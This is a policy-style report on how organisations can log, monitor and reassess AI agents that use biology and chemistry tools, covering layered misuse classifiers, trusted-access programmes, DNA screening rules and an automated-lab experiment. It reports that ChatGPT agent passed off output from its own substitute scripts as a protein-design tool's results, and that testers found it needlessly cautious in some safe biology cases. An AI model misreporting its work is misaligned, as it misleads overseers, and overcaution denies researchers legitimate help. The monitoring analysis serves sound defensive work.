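| Enzyme designer: the sequence, with a target of 15°C | 20 proposed versions | Run a program | None needed |
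| Cloud laboratory: test the 20 versions | An order number | Write | The chemist, at 14:10 |

The record should also include the chemist's request, her account, the time of each call, and the versions of the model and the tools. If it uses the register's name for each connection, an assessor can match any call to that connection's grade and last test. For retrieved data, a list of the records the agent opened is usually enough, and copying the six notebook pages into the log would create a second place from which they could leak.

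Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 2* recommends also recording the agent's plan and each revision of it, requests for more access or computing power, attempts to contact outside services or people, refusals and overrides as well as approvals, and the agent's stated reasons at key decisions. The stated reasons deserve less trust than the rest. When SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risk, asked OpenAI's ChatGPT agent to run a protein-design tool, the agent could not install it. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the agent wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's own. A log kept by the agent would probably have contained the same false claim, so the software that carries the tool calls should write the record.

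It also matters who gave each approval. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to ask the user before completing a purchase, sending an email or doing anything else that changes the outside world. In tests, the agent asked in 91% of relevant cases, and in nearly all of the most serious ones, such as payments. This protects users from the agent's mistakes, but it doesn't stop a user with bad intentions, who will approve what they asked for. In the table, the chemist approved her own order. For higher-risk work, the company would want a second person's approval recorded in that column.

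Some research products already keep part of this record so that scientists can check their work. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* (2026) describes a plugin that returns each analysis with its files, the origin of the data and explicit caveats. An assessor could use the same material if the organisation collects it.

### Reading the calls together

None of the chemist's five calls would stand out on its own. Read in order, they show that she asked for a summary and the agent ended up ordering experiments. She may have asked for more as the work went on, in which case the record will include her later messages, or the agent may have extended the task itself. A reviewer who saw only the laboratory order could not tell which had happened.

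The series of calls also shows that the company is probably developing a cold-water stain remover, which no single call would show. A competitor would pay for that information, so the record that makes oversight possible is itself sensitive.

Hazardous work can build up in the same way. Homeland Security Newswire points out that an agent can retrieve a paper, write a script, compare a sequence and suggest an experiment, with each step unobjectionable, and still produce an unsafe result. It concludes that oversight should focus on the plan as it evolves.

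This is why the Frontier Model Forum wants developers to monitor tool use separately from chat. A chat filter would check the chemist's request for a summary and the summary itself, but miss the laboratory order between them. The Forum adds that developers may have trouble finding data to build and test filters for tool use. This is plausible, since real cases of misuse through scientific tools are presumably scarce and companies have good reasons not to share their records of ordinary tool use.

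### The layers of review, and ChatGPT agent

People can't read every record, so developers usually run the fastest checks first. An automatic filter scans everything and flags sessions on sensitive subjects. A slower AI model reads those sessions more closely, and people with relevant expertise review what remains. These reviewers can then ask the user a question, withdraw a tool, close the account or do nothing. Users who have verified their identity may get wider access from the start.

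OpenAI documented such a system in unusual detail for ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025. The agent could browse the web, run code with limited network access and read users' files through connectors. As a precaution, OpenAI treated it as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry and applied the safeguards for that level. OpenAI defines "High" as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this.

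OpenAI consulted biosecurity experts and concluded that anyone who used the agent to cause such harm would need it repeatedly over weeks or months. If so, monitoring has a good chance of working, because reviewers would have time to notice the misuse.

The first layer was a classifier that checked whether content was about biology. If it was, the second layer, a reasoning model, classified the response as help with weapons, detailed help with high-risk work that also has legitimate uses, or general science. This classification determined whether the user could see the response. Both layers covered all of the agent's traffic, including users' messages, calls to external tools and final answers.

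| Check | Share of target content it caught | Share of its flags that were correct | Test material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | 96.0% | 73.7% | Similar to ordinary traffic |
| Reasoning monitor | 83.8% | 64.7% | Deliberately hard, including borderline cases and earlier misses |

OpenAI tuned both checks to catch as much as possible and accepted that they would sometimes block safe uses. Multiplying the two catch rates suggests that together the checks would catch about 80% of dangerous content. That estimate could be much too high or too low, because the tests used different material and the second was meant to be difficult.

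The model's own training also led it to respond safely to 88% and 97% of the prompts in two difficult sets, before any outside check. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, an independent critique, judged the training and the monitor "moderately robust" and warned that sophisticated users might get past them more often than the test prompts had. The testing organisation FAR.AI tested the agent for 40 hours and found it more resilient than other models it had tested comparably. FAR.AI also saw an advantage in monitoring the agent's reasoning as well as its answer, because a monitor can then consider the model's intent, but warned that the safeguards relied heavily on this one kind of monitoring.

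In addition to the automatic layers, OpenAI used software and human experts on biological threats to review conversations and identify users to ban, and said it might contact the police in extreme cases. It tested this process on two days of traffic from testers it had hired. The process flagged every active tester for human review, and staff banned them all. The test was easy because the testers were trying to get dangerous material. It also included no ordinary researchers, so it could not measure how many of them OpenAI would have banned by mistake.

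In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, written for NTI, Teran praised the system and asked how quickly OpenAI could detect and stop a malicious user. The system card gives no figure for this. Teran also wrote that OpenAI had focused on patterns of prolonged misuse instead of trying to block every dangerous question. The card describes both approaches, with blocking first, and all its published catch rates are for individual pieces of content.

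The risk that harmless-looking information from several sessions could add up to something worse remains mostly unmeasured. OpenAI considered this risk and judged it low because novices in a trial gained little from the agent. But the participants had only 60 minutes for each quiz, and OpenAI had designed the trial to detect only a large effect, so it is weak evidence about someone who uses the agent for weeks.

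### What changed in 2026

OpenAI has kept to much the same plan. It says it treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in biology and chemistry, as it had ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a safety approach similar to that of earlier models in the series. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI reports safer behaviour in severe cases where the risk comes from the broader context and no single request is explicit. The chemist's five calls are a harmless version of that situation. However, the claim is about how the model responds, so it doesn't show how well OpenAI's monitoring works.

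When a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, a less capable model answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic said at launch that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. Most biology and chemistry questions did trigger one, because the company had chosen to release the model early with a very broad filter and narrow the filter later.

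Anthropic narrowed the filter in August. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that biology fallbacks, in which a request goes to a weaker model, fell by about 85% in the company's own tests after staff rewrote the filter's rules, consulted experts and retrained it. Most everyday health and education questions now go through, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model. Anthropic checked that the new filter would "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, meaning research that can be used for good or harm. But it didn't publish a catch rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the change let more dangerous requests through.

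A fallback is much milder than a ban, so a company can tolerate far more false alarms. The student who asked about haemoglobin gets an answer from a slightly weaker model, and nobody has to investigate the student.

The other change came in June, when Anthropic began to keep all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It wanted to look for patterns of misuse, some of which appear only when an investigator can compare sessions, users and accounts, as TechRadar explained. Customers with confidential data objected. In September, Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that the company was backing away from the rule.

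The replacement keeps the records in cloud storage that the customer controls. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* sets out a phased introduction from autumn 2026, and until then eligible customers can use the Fable models with no retention. The new system sends alerts to the customer, and nobody at Anthropic reads them, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

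A customer like the detergent company would then have to do the human review itself. The chemist's manager already knows why she is interested in egg stains, which gives the company one advantage over Anthropic. But the company would also need someone who can recognise a worrying series of calls to biology tools, and few detergent makers employ such a person.

### Ten malicious sessions in ten million

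Suppose people run 10 million sessions a month with a life-science tool, and 10 of them are malicious (both numbers are invented). The first filter catches 90% of malicious sessions and flags 0.1% of legitimate ones. The second stage keeps 90% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones.

| Stage | Malicious sessions | Legitimate sessions | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10 | 9,999,990 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
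| After the first filter | 9 | About 10,000 | About 1 in 1,100 |
| After the second stage | About 8 | About 100 | About 1 in 13 |

Although the first filter clears 99.9% of legitimate sessions, about 99.9% of its alerts are still false. As in the search for rare tools, this happens because the target is rare, and here it is about a thousand times rarer.

If a specialist needs half an hour for each alert, checking every alert from the first filter would take about 5,000 hours a month, or 31 people working full time. Checking the 108 alerts from the second stage would take 54 hours, but the second stage misses about one of the nine malicious sessions that the first filter caught.

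The 1% is a demanding assumption, because the second stage receives only sessions that the first stage has already flagged as suspicious. If it kept 10% of the false alerts, the specialists would have to read about 1,000 legitimate sessions to find the same eight. OpenAI's published figures don't show which rate is realistic. On a test set with plenty of dangerous content, 64.7% of its reasoning monitor's flags were correct. That share would be far lower in traffic where one session in a million is malicious.

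Even the final list contains about 12 legitimate sessions for every malicious one, so a developer that closed every account on it would mostly be banning scientists. An alert at that stage is a good reason for a person to review the account's history or ask the user what the work is for.

Looking at accounts also helps to find people who run several malicious sessions. Each malicious session in the example has an 81% chance of reaching a specialist. If the chances were independent, someone who ran three such sessions would go unnoticed less than 1% of the time. The real gain would be smaller, because one person's sessions tend to look alike and a filter may misjudge all of them in the same way.

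### What monitoring costs researchers

A flag rate of 0.1% per session adds up for frequent users. At the rates in the example, a researcher who runs 200 sessions a month has a 91% chance of being flagged by the first filter at least once within a year. The chance that a specialist reads one of those sessions is only about 2%.

Those are averages, and false alarms will fall mostly on people whose work resembles what the filter is meant to catch. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity at Google DeepMind, said in the Financial Times article *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that the information someone would use to make a bioweapon also goes into antidotes and vaccines. The testers OpenAI hired for ChatGPT agent reported 25 cases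 where the agent seemed needlessly cautious about safe biology. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial projects.

Homeland Security Newswire warns that a system that treats ordinary biomedical research as suspicious would push that research into less accountable channels. False alarms would then harm security as well as science.

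The developers' main answer is trusted access, which can come with looser safeguards. Anthropic was already exempting some users from its filters after manually vetting their organisation's legitimacy, compliance with Anthropic's policies and information security. Researchers can now apply for more advanced capabilities through its Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Verified users can get the same model as everyone else. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes Fable 5.1, which anyone can use, and Mythos 5.1, which requires trusted access, as the same model with different levels of safeguards.

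OpenAI runs separate access programmes for its general models and for GPT‑Rosalind, its specialised biology model, which it opened to eligible organisations worldwide in September 2026. For the general models, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks for a verifiable identity and affiliation, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The institution must name a person to oversee access and watch for insider threats, and must report suspected misuse within 24 hours.

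Verification can reduce false alarms considerably. Suppose verified researchers account for 8,000 of the 10,000 false alerts from the first filter and none of the malicious sessions. If their alerts go to a separate queue, the main queue holds 9 malicious sessions among about 2,000, instead of 9 among about 10,000. But this relies on every verified user being honest, or at least on their employers noticing when one isn't. That is presumably why OpenAI asks for the named overseer and the 24-hour report. OpenAI also planned to keep blocking verified users of ChatGPT agent from getting help with weapons.

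These programmes suit large institutions best. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at a company event in June that drug companies already have protocols for dangerous biological material, and that AI developers can "piggyback" on them. A two-person start-up may lack such protocols, and an independent researcher has no institution to vouch for them. However, Anthropic tells applicants for its rare-disease grants that projects that trigger the biology filter may be eligible for exemptions.

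### Privacy and appeal

The record of the egg-stain project contained a trade secret after five tool calls. Records from a hospital or a drug company could also contain patients' details or unpublished results, and a developer that keeps such records for every customer is a very attractive target for thieves.

Keeping records for less time limits the damage. Under its 30-day rule, Anthropic promised to delete the data after 30 days in almost all cases, to log every time an employee looked at it, and not to train new models on it. The right period depends on what reviewers are looking for. OpenAI expects serious misuse to take weeks or months, so an organisation might keep full records for a month and keep only a count of each account's calls, by type of tool, for a year. A reviewer could then see from the counts that someone's use had changed without seeing what they were working on.

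Totals are enough for some purposes. The detergent company's assessor may only want to know how many laboratory orders the agent placed last month and how many people requested them. If the number of orders has risen from 4 to 40, the assessor can ask why without reading anybody's notebook. In small groups, however, totals can reveal what one person did. If only one chemist uses the enzyme designer, the tool's monthly total is a record of her work, so the company should combine it with other figures before circulating it. Totals also can't help the assessor find ten particular sessions among ten million.

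Homeland Security Newswire also recommends separating ordinary research use from an agent's attempts to take consequential action outside the system. The company could do this by keeping every detail of its laboratory orders but much less about literature searches, which are far more numerous and have much less effect on their own.

People also need a way to challenge a wrong decision, which requires knowing that one was made. Anthropic notifies users of each fallback, which meets that condition at least for the mildest response. OpenAI's terms for trusted access to its general models allow it to suspend a customer at its sole discretion and without a refund, and they describe no appeal. A fair process would give a general reason, let the researcher explain the work, and pass the case to a second specialist who had no part in the first decision. The workload would be manageable. With about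 100 legitimate sessions a month on the final list, the second specialist would hear ten cases a month even if specialists wrongly suspended one in ten of those users and all of them appealed.

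## What databases, synthesis companies and automated laboratories can record

The records described so far belong to whoever runs the agent or developed the model. Someone who runs an agent on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and use without the developer's involvement, may keep no log. But when that agent looks up a protein, orders DNA or books time on a robot, another organisation handles the request and can record it. Each organisation sees only the requests it handles, and some learn far more than others about the person running the agent.

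### Databases

Anyone can search most of the large public collections of sequences and protein structures, usually without an account. Other databases have controlled access, which means the host checks who is asking before it releases anything. The US National Institutes of Health, for example, runs dbGaP, a database that links people's genes to their health. A researcher who wants records on individuals has to apply through an institution and describe the project, and a committee decides whether to grant access. These checks are meant to protect study participants' privacy. The Biosecurity Data Levels would use similar checks to keep hazardous viral data from people who might misuse it.

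The host of an open database can log the time of each request, the network address it came from, the record requested and the amount of data sent. A host that controls access can also log a name, an institution and an approved project. Neither host sees what the user asked the agent or what the agent did with the data. The student's request for haemoglobin would be one line in the log, similar to thousands of others.

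A database host can't reliably tell an agent from a person. Speed is a poor clue, because biologists have used ordinary scripts to download records for decades. Well-behaved software includes its name in each request, but the host can't confirm that the name is accurate. An AI developer can sign its agents' requests cryptographically, which lets the host verify which company's agent is calling. The signature doesn't identify the user, though, and an agent running on somebody's own computer probably won't have one.

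*Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools* (Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), a study for RAND, found that safeguards built into biological tools did not reliably keep out today's AI agents. A host that wants to control access therefore has to check the person or organisation responsible for the agent, as dbGaP does for its researchers.

When many people use a database through one connector, the database's host may be unable to tell them apart. Suppose 5,000 people each look up four records a day through a connector that runs on an AI company's servers. The host sees 20,000 daily requests from a single customer. If one user goes from four look-ups to 400, the host's total rises by only 2%, which is less than the normal variation between weekdays. The connector's operator, who can count requests by user, would see that user's requests increase a hundredfold.

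Two US bills announced in September 2026 would give the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, more responsibility for biological data and infrastructure. National Law Review's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure* lists the duties, which include managing the security of genetic data systems and training federal staff. The duties are mostly about keeping attackers out. None of those listed is to warn anyone when an authorised user starts behaving unusually, which is the warning an assessor would most want.

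The detergent company can do something similar for its own agent. Where a database offers accounts, the company can give the agent a separate one, ask the host for a monthly count of its requests, and compare that count with the company's own log. If the host counted 900 requests and the log shows 600, either the log is incomplete or somebody else is using the account.

### DNA synthesis companies

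A laboratory that needs a piece of DNA can send the sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and ships it back. The company can check whether the DNA could contribute to harm (sequence screening) and who wants it and why (customer screening).

In *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes how his company and other DNA suppliers screen both orders and customers. The supplier first checks the order for sequences associated with pathogens, toxins or other biological risks. If it finds one, it looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Many suppliers follow a common protocol from the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, but Gammack calls the arrangement "largely an honor system". Screening costs money and delays orders, so a supplier that skips it can win business from one that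 doesn't.

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2023) published baseline standards for the industry. In a companion guide, HHS advised suppliers to verify that a customer is legitimate when an order contains a sequence of concern or is for certain benchtop synthesisers, which are machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory.

DNA from a cleared order may still be harmful. Most screening systems compare orders with known pathogens and toxins, and Gammack expects this to become less reliable as AI designs sequences that look less like anything in nature. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, a post from the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, Monrad and colleagues (2026) warn that AI agents may have made many current screening methods inadequate unless they are updated. Chan and colleagues point out that an insider at a respectable institution can also get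 past customer checks.

A synthesis company's records are much more informative than a database's. They hold the exact sequence, the customer, the delivery address and the supplier's decision on the order. If the detergent company's agent ordered DNA for 20 redesigned enzymes, the supplier would know exactly what the agent had produced, even if the detergent company's own log had failed. The supplier may not know that an agent was involved, because the order would come from the company's ordinary account.

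### Screening law at the end of 2026

On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a national policy on screening synthetic DNA and RNA. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy any synthetic DNA, RNA or benchtop synthesisers from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, keep records for at least eight years, and use a NIST-verified system to screen every order above a short minimum length. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

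It replaces an April 2024 framework, described in ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, that also made screening a condition of federal research funding. Suppliers largely vouched for themselves under that framework, but NIST will now test both screening systems and suppliers. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. Benchtop synthesisers will have to block any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

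The old framework asked suppliers to report suspicious orders. Under the new one, verified screening providers will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report any concern they can't resolve. NTI describes no duty to record whether an AI agent designed the sequence or placed the order.

The policy doesn't cover privately funded buyers, so the detergent company could still use an uncertified supplier. Suppliers that serve both federally funded and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but they don't have to. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report, quotes biosecurity researchers who welcomed the policy with reservations. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but said NIST has a lot to do in a short time without guaranteed funding. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins was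 concerned that the policy covers only new benchtop machines, although many are already in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs but doesn't require them.

Only Congress can close the gap for private buyers nationwide. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), introduced in January, would require the Secretary of Commerce to write binding security rules for synthetic DNA. A House bill has a similar aim. Both were still pending on 12 November, and NTI hopes Congress will pass a combined version early in its next term. Support is unusually broad for a new regulation. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) introduces an open letter calling for such a law. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it, as did leaders of American DNA manufacturers.

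The United Kingdom published screening guidance in 2024 but had not made it compulsory by August 2026. Ministers were then considering changing existing law to require suppliers to verify that customers are legitimate and report red flags to the authorities, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*. The same sources said the government was also considering whether to intervene in partnerships between AI companies and academic institutions that hold large genomic datasets. Intervening in those partnerships would affect what AI systems can reach much more directly than DNA screening does.

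The European Commission has included gene synthesis screening in a proposed biotechnology law, according to ARI (2026), a US advocacy group. The law will impose no duties until the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree on a text and it takes effect.

Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that US rules could spread screening abroad, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell in the American market. This seems plausible for large suppliers, but the rules would give a company with no American customers little reason to screen.

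### Chemical suppliers

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments declare each year which sites make, process or use scheduled chemicals above certain quantities. They collect the figures for these declarations from companies. They must also notify the OPCW at least 30 days before transferring chemicals on the most tightly controlled schedule to another country. National export licences also record the foreign buyer's name and the stated use.

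These records serve the treaty well but are not much help in monitoring an AI agent. A factory's annual total can't show that one account's purchases changed in March. An unlisted chemical may leave only an ordinary sales record. As with DNA, an invoice doesn't show whether a person or an agent chose the item.

The European Union's 2019 regulation on explosives precursors, chemicals that can be used to make explosives, requires sellers to report suspicious transactions to a national contact point within 24 hours. Britain's Poisons Act puts a similar duty on sellers of certain poisons. Sellers are supposed to consider whether the customer seems unclear about the intended use or wants an unusual quantity. When an AI agent orders through a website, the seller can judge only the order and the account's history, without a conversation in which a person might have struggled to explain the purchase.

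### The OpenAI and Ginkgo experiments

An automated laboratory could record more than any other host, because its software directs the physical work. OpenAI's experiments with Ginkgo Bioworks show how much of that work a model can take over. *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (OpenAI, February 2026) reports that GPT‑5 and Ginkgo's cloud laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein without growing living cells. They used 580 plates, each with hundreds of tiny wells, and cut the cost of making the protein by 40%.

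The technical paper *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, explains who did what. The last column of the table shows where a laboratory could add a check for misuse.

| Step | Who or what did it | Possible misuse check |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the goal and the protein | People | Approve the project and its DNA |
| Design the mixtures on each plate | GPT‑5 | Apply the developer's own filters |
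| Test whether the robots can run the design | Validation software | Compare the design with the approved project |
| Write the robots' protocols | Ginkgo staff | Limit what any design can make the robots do |
| Obtain new ingredients | People, from GPT‑5's suggestions | Review each new material |
| Prepare and load materials | Mostly people | Confirm that the materials match the order |
| Mix, incubate and measure | Robots | Stop a run that leaves the approved limits |
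| Interpret results and plan the next round | GPT‑5 | Hold unusual results for review |

Every design had to pass the validation software, so that is the obvious place for an automatic check. The software tested such things as plate layout, volumes and whether the ingredients were in stock. Enough designs failed that Smith and colleagues had GPT‑5 produce twice as many as they needed. But the software tested only whether an experiment could run, so a harmful experiment could pass every test.

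The software also caught only problems that somebody had written a rule for. Two of 480 plates had fundamental flaws that were found only after the robots had run them. In one, GPT‑5 had changed a fixed quantity and overfilled the wells, and the team then added a rule against it. In the other, a small error in GPT‑5's code left every well without most of its ingredients. That is a good record for a quality check, but misuse would be harder to catch because a malicious customer would be looking for gaps in the rules.

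The most important restriction was that people chose the protein before GPT‑5 designed anything. It was a harmless fluorescent protein that laboratories use as a standard test, and GPT‑5 could change only the mixture around it. Ginkgo's staff also wrote all the robots' protocols, which limited the model to a fixed set of operations. A laboratory that let an agent choose the DNA as well would lose the first protection and would need to check each sequence much as a synthesis company does.

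Checking all 36,000 mixtures by hand would be impractical, since it would take 600 hours at one minute each. Checking the 580 plates at ten minutes each would take about 97 hours, which is feasible over six months but tedious enough that reviewers would probably stop paying attention. It makes more sense to review changes, such as new ingredients. GPT‑5 suggested more than 20 of these, and people had to find a supplier for each one they added. A specialist could have assessed all of the suggestions in a day or two.

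The experiments give less evidence of what the laboratory connection added to the model. Performance jumped in the fourth of six rounds, when GPT‑5 first had a computer, web access and the paper that described the previous best method. But people improved the DNA and the cell extract at about the same time, so the results can't separate the effect of the tools from that of better materials. The 40% saving, from $698 to $422 per gram, also comes from follow-up tests in small tubes, and people did at least the first of those by hand. The team tried one of the improved mixtures on 12 other proteins and could detect nine of them.

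From the fourth round, Smith and colleagues gave GPT‑5 the laboratory's own records, including batch numbers for ingredients, liquid-handling errors and the actual length of each incubation. These records helped the model interpret its results. An investigator could also use them to reconstruct what the robots had made without relying on the agent's account.

### What cloud laboratories say about screening

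Ginkgo has backed compulsory screening for synthetic DNA. The Office of Senator Cotton lists it among the endorsers of the Senate bill, along with two large DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies. Senator Klobuchar, the bill's co-sponsor, said it was meant to ensure that companies know who their customers are and how they will use genetic material. But endorsing a bill on DNA sales doesn't commit Ginkgo to screening every experiment. The protein work doesn't show whether the company does so either, because the customer was OpenAI, a partner Ginkgo knew well, and the project was plainly harmless.

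Sentinel Bio is starting a programme on the security of automated laboratories, contract research companies and physical materials such as live pathogens. Monrad and colleagues write that nobody yet knows how to design safeguards across the biological supply chain that balance access and effectiveness. They hope that the longer experience with DNA screening will help.

Until there is a common standard, a customer has to ask each laboratory what checks it makes. The detergent company's assessor would want to know whether the laboratory verifies new customers, whether anyone reviews the purpose of an experiment, and whether an agent can request new materials without a person's approval. The assessor would also want to know where the laboratory gets its DNA. Ginkgo made the DNA for the protein experiments itself and outsourced only the bulk production, so an outside supplier's screening may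 not cover all the DNA that a laboratory's robots use.

### Getting a warning to an assessor

Each host could send a different warning, but the existing channels mostly lead to the authorities or back to the customer.

| Host | Warning it could send | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| Database | An account moves from single look-ups to bulk downloads | The user's institution, if the host has it on file |
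| DNA synthesis company | An order raises a concern that the customer can't explain | US federal authorities, under the new policy |
| Chemical supplier | A purchase doesn't fit the customer's business | National authorities, for some listed substances |
| Automated laboratory | An agent requests materials or steps outside the approved project | The customer's named contact, if the contract provides one |

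A report to the FBI may stop a dangerous customer, but an assessor at an AI company might never learn that the customer had used an AI agent. Monrad and colleagues want to develop ways for more parts of the supply chain to report signs of misuse to law enforcement. That would solve this problem only if information also reached the assessor. Combining warnings from several hosts is even harder.

The detergent company can include a channel for warnings in the contract for its own connections. The cloud laboratory could warn both the chemist's manager and the assessor whenever an order falls outside the approved enzyme work. The warning should not go only to the chemist, who may be the person causing the concern.

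Hosts could also ask on their order forms whether an AI agent chose the item or placed the order. Most customers have no reason to lie, so their answers would let assessors count how often agents order DNA, chemicals and experiments. The answers would be useless for screening individuals, because a malicious customer would lie.

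## Deciding when a change in access calls for a new assessment

The detergent company's register records when each connection was last tested and with which model, but someone has to decide how long each result stays valid.

The register, the tests and the logs form a cycle because each can show that another is out of date. A new entry in the register needs a new test. The logs, and any warnings from databases or laboratories, may reveal a use that no test covered, such as an agent passing one tool's output straight to another. The assessor then adds that combination to the register and tests it.

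### Fixed dates and events

The Frontier Model Forum recommends continuously reassessing the risks of agents that use biological tools. Nobody can run a protein-design test continuously, so an organisation has to choose whether to run one on fixed dates, after particular events, or both.

Reviews on fixed dates are easy to audit and can find changes that nobody noticed. But a six-monthly review is slow for a product that gains a tool every month, and if nothing has changed, it takes specialists away from more useful work to write the same report again. Reviews triggered by events put the effort where something has changed, but they don't happen if nobody notices the event.

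Scheduled reviews and event triggers work best together. If changes arrive evenly through the year, a review every six months leaves each change unassessed for three months on average. If event triggers catch nine in ten changes before release and the review finds the rest, the average falls to about nine days. The missed changes still wait three months on average, so the triggers need to be most reliable for the most serious changes.

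Different events cast doubt on different parts of an assessment.

| Event | What may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A new model | How well the agent uses each tool | Tests of high-grade tools, and of any tool the old model could not operate |
| A new class of tool | What the agent can do | Grading, then a test of the tool alone and with the existing tools |
| A move from read to write permission | The assumption that mistakes stay inside the system | A test on a dummy service, and the rules on who approves actions |
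| A new dataset | The grade of the data | Data grading, and limits on bulk downloads |
| A jump in adoption | The capacity to review alerts | Staffing and filter settings |
| An incident or near miss | Whichever assumption failed | Every part of the assessment that relied on it |

A tool doesn't need a new test when many more people start using it, because it adds as much to the agent's abilities as it did before. But if the number of users triples, specialists who used to read 100 alerts a month will get about 300, and they will read them less carefully unless the company hires more people or adjusts the filter.

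Small changes can add up without triggering a new assessment. Suppose a company reassesses an agent only when a new tool raises its success rate on harmless tasks by at least 10 percentage points. Five tools that add 3 points each would not trigger an assessment, although together they might add 15. The assessor should therefore compare each new version with the agent as it was at the last full assessment, rather than with the previous version.

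### Why a finding covers only the tools in the test

Misuse risk depends partly on how people build a model into applications, as NIST points out in its 2025 draft guide. A test result therefore describes one model with one set of tools and permissions. For example, SecureBio's finding that ChatGPT agent could not install a protein-design tool would no longer apply if an operator installed the tool in advance.

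A finding that an agent can do something dangerous is more likely to remain true when the agent's configuration changes than a finding that it can't. Adding a second tool probably won't remove a dangerous ability the agent already had, but it might create a new one.

The 16 connectors listed in the Claude Science documentation make 120 pairs and more than 65,000 possible sets, which is too many to test. Testing the agent with every tool switched on is more practical, because a reassuring result usually applies to the smaller sets as well.

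An agent with fewer tools can pose more risk in two cases. First, an agent with dozens of tools may choose badly among them and do better with only the right three, so the assessor should also test the most worrying pairs of tools separately. Second, the removed tool may have been a safeguard, such as a program that screens sequences before the agent orders DNA.

### NIST's survey of monitoring

There is no agreed schedule for new assessments. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4) examines how organisations monitor AI systems after release, drawing on 87 papers and on three workshops in 2025 with more than 250 participants. It sorts monitoring into six categories. The last column below is not from NIST and lists what an assessor's own records could contribute to each category.

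| Category | NIST's question | Useful records |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Test scores with and without each tool |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Failed tool calls |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to humans and high quality? | How often people correct or reject the agent's actions |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Alerts and what reviewers concluded |
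| Compliance | Does it adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Overdue assessments |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Very few |

None of the report's categories specifically covers whether a system can reach more data or tools than before. An agent that gains a laboratory connection and uses it without error would pass a functionality check, because it works as intended. The change would matter most under security, which includes misuse, but the only barrier the report lists specifically for security is the difficulty of detecting deceptive behaviour by AI systems. The report does not discuss chemical or biological weapons.

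Several of the gaps it found are still relevant to tool access. Workshop participants said they lacked trusted standards for monitoring and good ways to share information between companies. They had trouble collecting logs from systems spread across several places, as is normal for an agent whose tools run on other people's computers. One said it was hard to keep up with vendors' rapid releases and make sure staff could monitor each new feature before using it. Others wanted organisations to set "deviation thresholds" in advance, so that a large enough change would trigger a review.

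Rao and colleagues report no settled answers on when to monitor. Participants asked how often to monitor and whether to do so on a fixed schedule or in response to events. One asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" NIST still had no schedule to offer organisations nearly two years after advising them to monitor AI systems' connections.

### The EU's code of practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets a more definite rule. Its safety and security chapter covers the most advanced models, and developers who sign it must always assess certain risks, including CBRN weapons. They must also give the EU's AI Office a report that explains why a model's risks are acceptable and names the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold.

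Developers must update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the explanation. One of the Code's examples is a material change in the model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances (roughly, what its set-up allows it to do) through "access to additional tools". Another is a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems. A serious incident or near miss also counts, even if it involved a similar model from another company.

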